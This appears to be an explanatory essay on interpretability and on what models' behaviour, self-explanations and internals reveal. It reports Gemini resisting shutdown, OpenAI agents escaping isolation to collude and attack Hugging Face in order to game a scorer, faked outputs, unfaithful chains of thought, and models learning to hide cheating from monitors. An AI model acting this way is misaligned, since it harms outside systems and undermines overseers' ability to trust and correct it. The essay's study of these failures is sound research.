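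One reader of Google DeepMind's study interpreted its results differently. In this interpretation, a model infers that a shutdown would interfere with its goal, as it would with almost any goal, and allows it only because explicit instructions take priority. Both interpretations predict full compliance once the instructions are clear. Their predictions differ for harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid, but the experiment didn't include any.

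Rewording the prompt was therefore enough to show why Gemini resisted in one version and not in another. It didn't show whether the model has a mild preference for staying on, which the researchers say this setup is too noisy to measure.

### Reading the messages of 1,200 agents

Behaviour can also reveal motives outside planned experiments. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by running commands. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' motives on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

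OpenAI had given the agents exercises in exploiting software flaws, and an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of such exercises cannot be solved by the permitted method. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it, rather than to get the answers. Many were already confident that their exercise had no legitimate solution, and had found a way to fake the proof of success. But they had read a paper about the exercises and inferred that the scorer would check how they got the proof.

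That inference was wrong, because OpenAI ran no such check and the agents could have got full marks without the attack. Their false belief explains why they put so much effort into an unnecessary attack, which a complete list of their commands would not explain. Dennett's defence of beliefs as real patterns relies on cases like this.

The evidence consists of more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that learning about the scorer was the most common reason agents gave for joining. Other agents wanted solutions to particular exercises or access to shared resources. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but thought it would help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

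Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the investigators left much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were copies of the same model. Its analyses often adopted the agent's point of view, which may have made the agents' reasons look better than they were. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained outputs that agents had deliberately falsified, although the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

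The messages don't show why the agents were so ready to help each other. One researcher noted that training had taught them to collaborate in some situations, but the investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### Adding without carrying

What a model writes is less reliable as evidence of how it calculates. When researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, how it had added 36 and 59, it replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the features involved and found another method, with two paths that run in parallel:

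- One path estimates the size of the answer. It combines "near 36" with "near 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. It has memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The carrying method also gives 95, so Claude's account predicts the right answer but misdescribes how the network reached it.

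The two methods would fail on different sums. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85, and will make similar mistakes wherever there is a carry. The network would also get 85 if its estimate were 88 instead of 92, but it could make this kind of mistake on any sum whose size it estimates badly.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, and it learned to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

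The features for a 6 and a 9 are also active in texts that contain no written sum. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, they help the model predict the year of publication, 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. Replacing these features with the ones for two 9s changed the predicted year to 1998, which nobody would expect from Claude's account of carrying.

### Fourteen months in a year

The structure of a network's activations can also mislead people about how it computes an answer. The open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly when asked which month is six months after August. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 into February. Its activations for the twelve months lie in a circle, like the hours on a clock, which could wrongly suggest that it moves six places round the circle.

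They tested this with interchange interventions that used only linear maps, which avoided the construction that can fit any algorithm to any network. When they copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model answered "February" about as reliably as it answers such questions on its own. Copying activations from the question about August into an unrelated sum made the model output 14, or sometimes 114. Such swaps gave the predicted number in over 60 per cent of cases, counting both kinds of answer.

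At this stage the network still distinguishes 3 from 15, although both correspond to March and would be the same point on a circle of twelve months.

The finding also helps to locate some of Llama's mistakes. The model tends to get questions such as "what is twenty months after October?" wrong. The right sum is 10 + 20 = 30, which corresponds to June. When the researchers copied the activations from questions the model had answered wrongly, they recovered the correct sum in 63 per cent of tests. The model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month, which its wrong answers alone would not show.

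The network uses circles for the addition, but their positions repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, which fits decimal numbers and not months. On the circle of 10, for example, 14 is at the same place as 4, so the network needs a circle with a longer period to tell them apart. The researchers identified 28 neurons, about 0.2 per cent of those in one part of a layer, that add this way for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. The researchers could change the answer by moving the activations to another position on these circles, but only after enlarging the circles tenfold, so the circles may be only part of the mechanism.

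### Orbits without Newton's law

Accurate predictions can suggest that a network has discovered a law when it hasn't. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict their next positions accurately. The orbits came from Newton's law of gravitation, in which the force on a planet is

*F* = *GmM*/*r*²,

where *G* is a constant, *m* and *M* are the masses of the planet and its sun, and *r* is the distance between them. The researchers then trained the network further to output the force, and searched for a formula that matched its answers. The formula they found was not Newton's, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

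Predicting the next point of an orbit takes little physics. A prediction that the Earth will move exactly as far tomorrow as it did today, in the same direction, ignores gravity completely but is off by only about 44,000 kilometres, or 0.03 per cent of the Earth's distance from the Sun. Someone who knows that orbits are ellipses can do far better, still without any idea of force. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

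Vafa's test also examined the network's outputs, not its circuits. The network had to produce something new, which would have been easy if it had been using Newton's law. The changing formulas make it unlikely that the network used a single law for its original predictions, although it might represent Newton's law in a form that the extra training failed to use.

### Smooth averages of sudden gains

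A model's loss measures how badly it predicts text on average. The loss usually falls along a smooth curve as developers train larger models on more text. In 2023 Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed that such a curve could combine the effects of many separate skills, each of which a network learns abruptly, so a smooth curve may not mean that models improve gradually at everything.

Suppose the *k*th most common skill is needed with a frequency proportional to 1/*k*², and a network learns the most common skills first. Each skill contributes to the loss until the network learns it, and then contributes nothing. The loss falls to 5.8 per cent of its original value after 10 skills, 3.0 per cent after 20 and 1.5 per cent after 40. Doubling the number of learned skills roughly halves the remaining loss, so the total falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill all at once. More generally,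 if the frequencies are proportional to 1/*k*^(α+1), the loss remaining after *n* skills is roughly proportional to 1/*n*^α.

Michaud and colleagues saw this happen in small networks trained on many separate puzzles. The loss on each puzzle dropped suddenly, but the average loss declined smoothly. As in Simpson's paradox, the average is correct but doesn't describe any of the groups in it. A developer can use the average to forecast a larger model's loss, but not to predict which skill the model will gain next.

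Some sudden gains, however, come from the scoring method. If a ten-digit answer counts only when every digit is right, raising per-digit accuracy from 80 to 99 per cent raises the score from 11 to 90 per cent. Here the network improves steadily at the fine level, but the coarse score makes the improvement look abrupt.

### Where to end a line

Only the internals show how a network does some tasks that look simple from outside. In October 2025 Anthropic published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text wrapped to a fixed width, as in an old email. To put the line breaks in the right places, the model needs the line width in characters, but its input consists of tokens rather than characters and doesn't state the width.

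Suppose the lines are 40 characters wide and the present line already has 34. The word "but" needs four more characters, including the space before it, so it fits. "Because" needs eight, so the model should start a new line. The network makes this decision in several steps:

1. It adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Several attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, share this work, and each supplies part of the count.
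2. It works out the width of the earlier lines from the counts at the points where they ended.
3. It compares the present count with the width to estimate how much space is left.
4. It compares this space with the length of the word it is likely to write next, and predicts a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The network represents each count as a point on a curve that winds through about six dimensions. Similar counts have nearby points, but the bends in the curve keep distant counts well apart. This takes far fewer dimensions than giving every possible count its own.

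The comparison in step 3 relies on this shape. As a simplified example, suppose the network represents a count *c* by the angle 3*c* degrees and a width *w* by the angle 3*w* degrees. An attention head that rotates the first angle by 15 degrees responds in proportion to

cos(3*w* − 3*c* − 15),

with the angle in degrees. This is greatest when *w* − *c* = 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters are left. Other heads rotate by other amounts, and together they give a good estimate of the remaining space. In step 4 the network represents the space left and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a simple weighted sum is enough to tell whether the word fits.

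Someone who only wants to predict the line breaks can count characters and ignore the mechanism, but knowing the mechanism also helps predict errors that the counting rule doesn't. The researchers found that inserting the characters "@@", which have a special meaning in some computer files, disrupted the heads that keep the count and changed where the model predicted the line would end.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similarly hidden step in poetry. Claude completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break before the second line, although a model that produces one token at a time might be expected to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing these features at the line break and strengthening one for "green" changed the last word, while doing the same at other tokens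 had no effect. Readers can tell from the finished poem that the model can rhyme, but not when it chose the word.

### What circuit tracing leaves out

These successes are selected cases. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then revealed only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model doesn't always plan or because the method sometimes misses the plan.

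One difficulty is that researchers trace a replacement model, in which 30 million features approximate the work of Claude's neurons. If a neuron's true contribution is 10 and the features supply only 8, an error node adds the missing 2. These corrections make the replacement match Claude exactly on the prompt being studied, so the match is not evidence that the features are right. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, so whatever passes through them remains unexplained.

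The companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (2025), reports that without these corrections, called error nodes, the replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in only about half of cases. The method also copies the original's attention patterns without explaining them. It can therefore show what information moved from one token to another, but not why the model attended to the token it came from.

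To check a traced path, researchers suppress its features in the original network and see whether the output changes as expected. This test gives good evidence about the suppressed features but weaker evidence about longer chains of features, because some links in the replacement model may not exist in the original network.

In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) also object that the concepts in such a diagram may come from the people who label it rather than from the model. Lindsey and colleagues reduce this risk by fixing their labels before measuring an intervention's effects. But a successful intervention shows only that a group of features has the expected effect, and another label might fit the group just as well.

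Pafla and colleagues also doubt that internal explanations help the people who use a model. They imagine a clinic that scores patients with chest pain and treats anyone with two points or more as urgent. A nurse can see that a patient has 1.5 points and that a positive blood test would add one point, making the case urgent. Users would find it harder to work out the effect of a change from a diagram of a model's features.

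### Simple methods first?

Given these limits, some researchers think the field has neglected easier methods. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) argues that well-designed experiments with prompts are a behavioural science in their own right. Such experiments revealed that models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, and that adding "let's think step by step" helps them solve maths problems. The paper says that work on internals has so far mostly confirmed what researchers already suspected. It cites the microprocessor study as a warning against looking inside a system without taking advantage of the easy ways to manipulate it.

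Claude's method of addition is a counterexample, since its answers and its own explanation both pointed to ordinary carrying. But prompts can sometimes separate the steps of a process too. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) reviews tests of whether models can keep track of what other people believe. In one, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, could say this person would expect chocolate. But it often gave the same answer when the bag was transparent, which suggests it had only learned the usual form of the test.

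Another study found that many of these errors disappeared when the prompt stated that people can see what is in a transparent bag. The models could often reason about the belief but had failed to work out what transparency implies. This is the same kind of conclusion as the one about Llama's months, and the researchers reached it without examining the models' activations.

In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind made a similar case from within the field in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They had stopped treating complete reverse-engineering of networks as their main goal. They now recommend choosing problems on which progress can be measured, trying the simplest method first, and using more elaborate methods only if it fails. The same team had run the shutdown study, in which reading the model's reasoning and rewording the prompt were enough to explain its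 behaviour.

Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the older goal the same month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that the field has made steady progress towards simpler and more faithful circuits. He gave the example of networks trained with most of their weights set to zero, which have much smaller circuits than ordinary networks for the same task. Training such networks takes a lot of compute, and it isn't clear how far the approach can extend to the largest models.

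Starting with simple methods is sensible when researchers want to explain a particular behaviour and can vary the prompt. Gao's side has a stronger case when it comes to failures that nobody has thought to test. An experimenter who had never looked inside Claude would have had little reason to try "@@" in the middle of a line.

### Written reasoning as a coarse description

Many recent models write out a chain of thought before they answer. This text is a coarse description of the network's computation, because it contains only a few words for many billions of arithmetic operations. Unlike a thermometer reading, it is also part of the process it describes, because the network uses earlier tokens to produce later ones. A chain of thought is faithful if it accurately describes what the answer depended on.

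In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning was faithful to how they reached their answers by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switches to the suggested answer when the hint is present, the hint has probably influenced it. In such cases Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its circuit tracing, describes a maths problem in which Claude first settled on the final number and then worked out steps that would lead to it. Someone reading those steps would think they had produced the answer.

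In these cases, the network could use the information without writing anything down. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that chains of thought are more informative when a task is too hard to do without them. A model can silently follow a hint that says "the answer is C". If it has to decipher the hint in ten steps, some of those steps will probably appear in the text. In their experiments, models needed considerable help to hide the reasoning for such tasks from a monitor, a second system that reads the text and looks for signs of trouble.

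The shutdown study fits this distinction reasonably well. Gemini wrote that it wanted to finish its task, and its behaviour changed as expected when the researchers' rewording removed the conflict with that task. The rewording tested the written reason independently, so this case is more convincing than one that relies on the text alone.

METR's investigators had no such test, but the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their written reasoning. In their chains of thought, at least 20 per cent of the agents expressed interest in altering the record of their actions. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the agents may have been this open because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models had little reason to learn to hide anything there.

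Training can remove this frankness. In another 2025 experiment, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat. With too much of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. A clean chain of thought is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour if developers have trained the model to produce one.

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Monitorability is how well someone reading a model's written reasoning can tell what the model is doing. As it falls, investigators will miss more of a model's reasons if they read only the transcripts, and will have to rely more on experiments that change the prompt or the activations and measure the effect.
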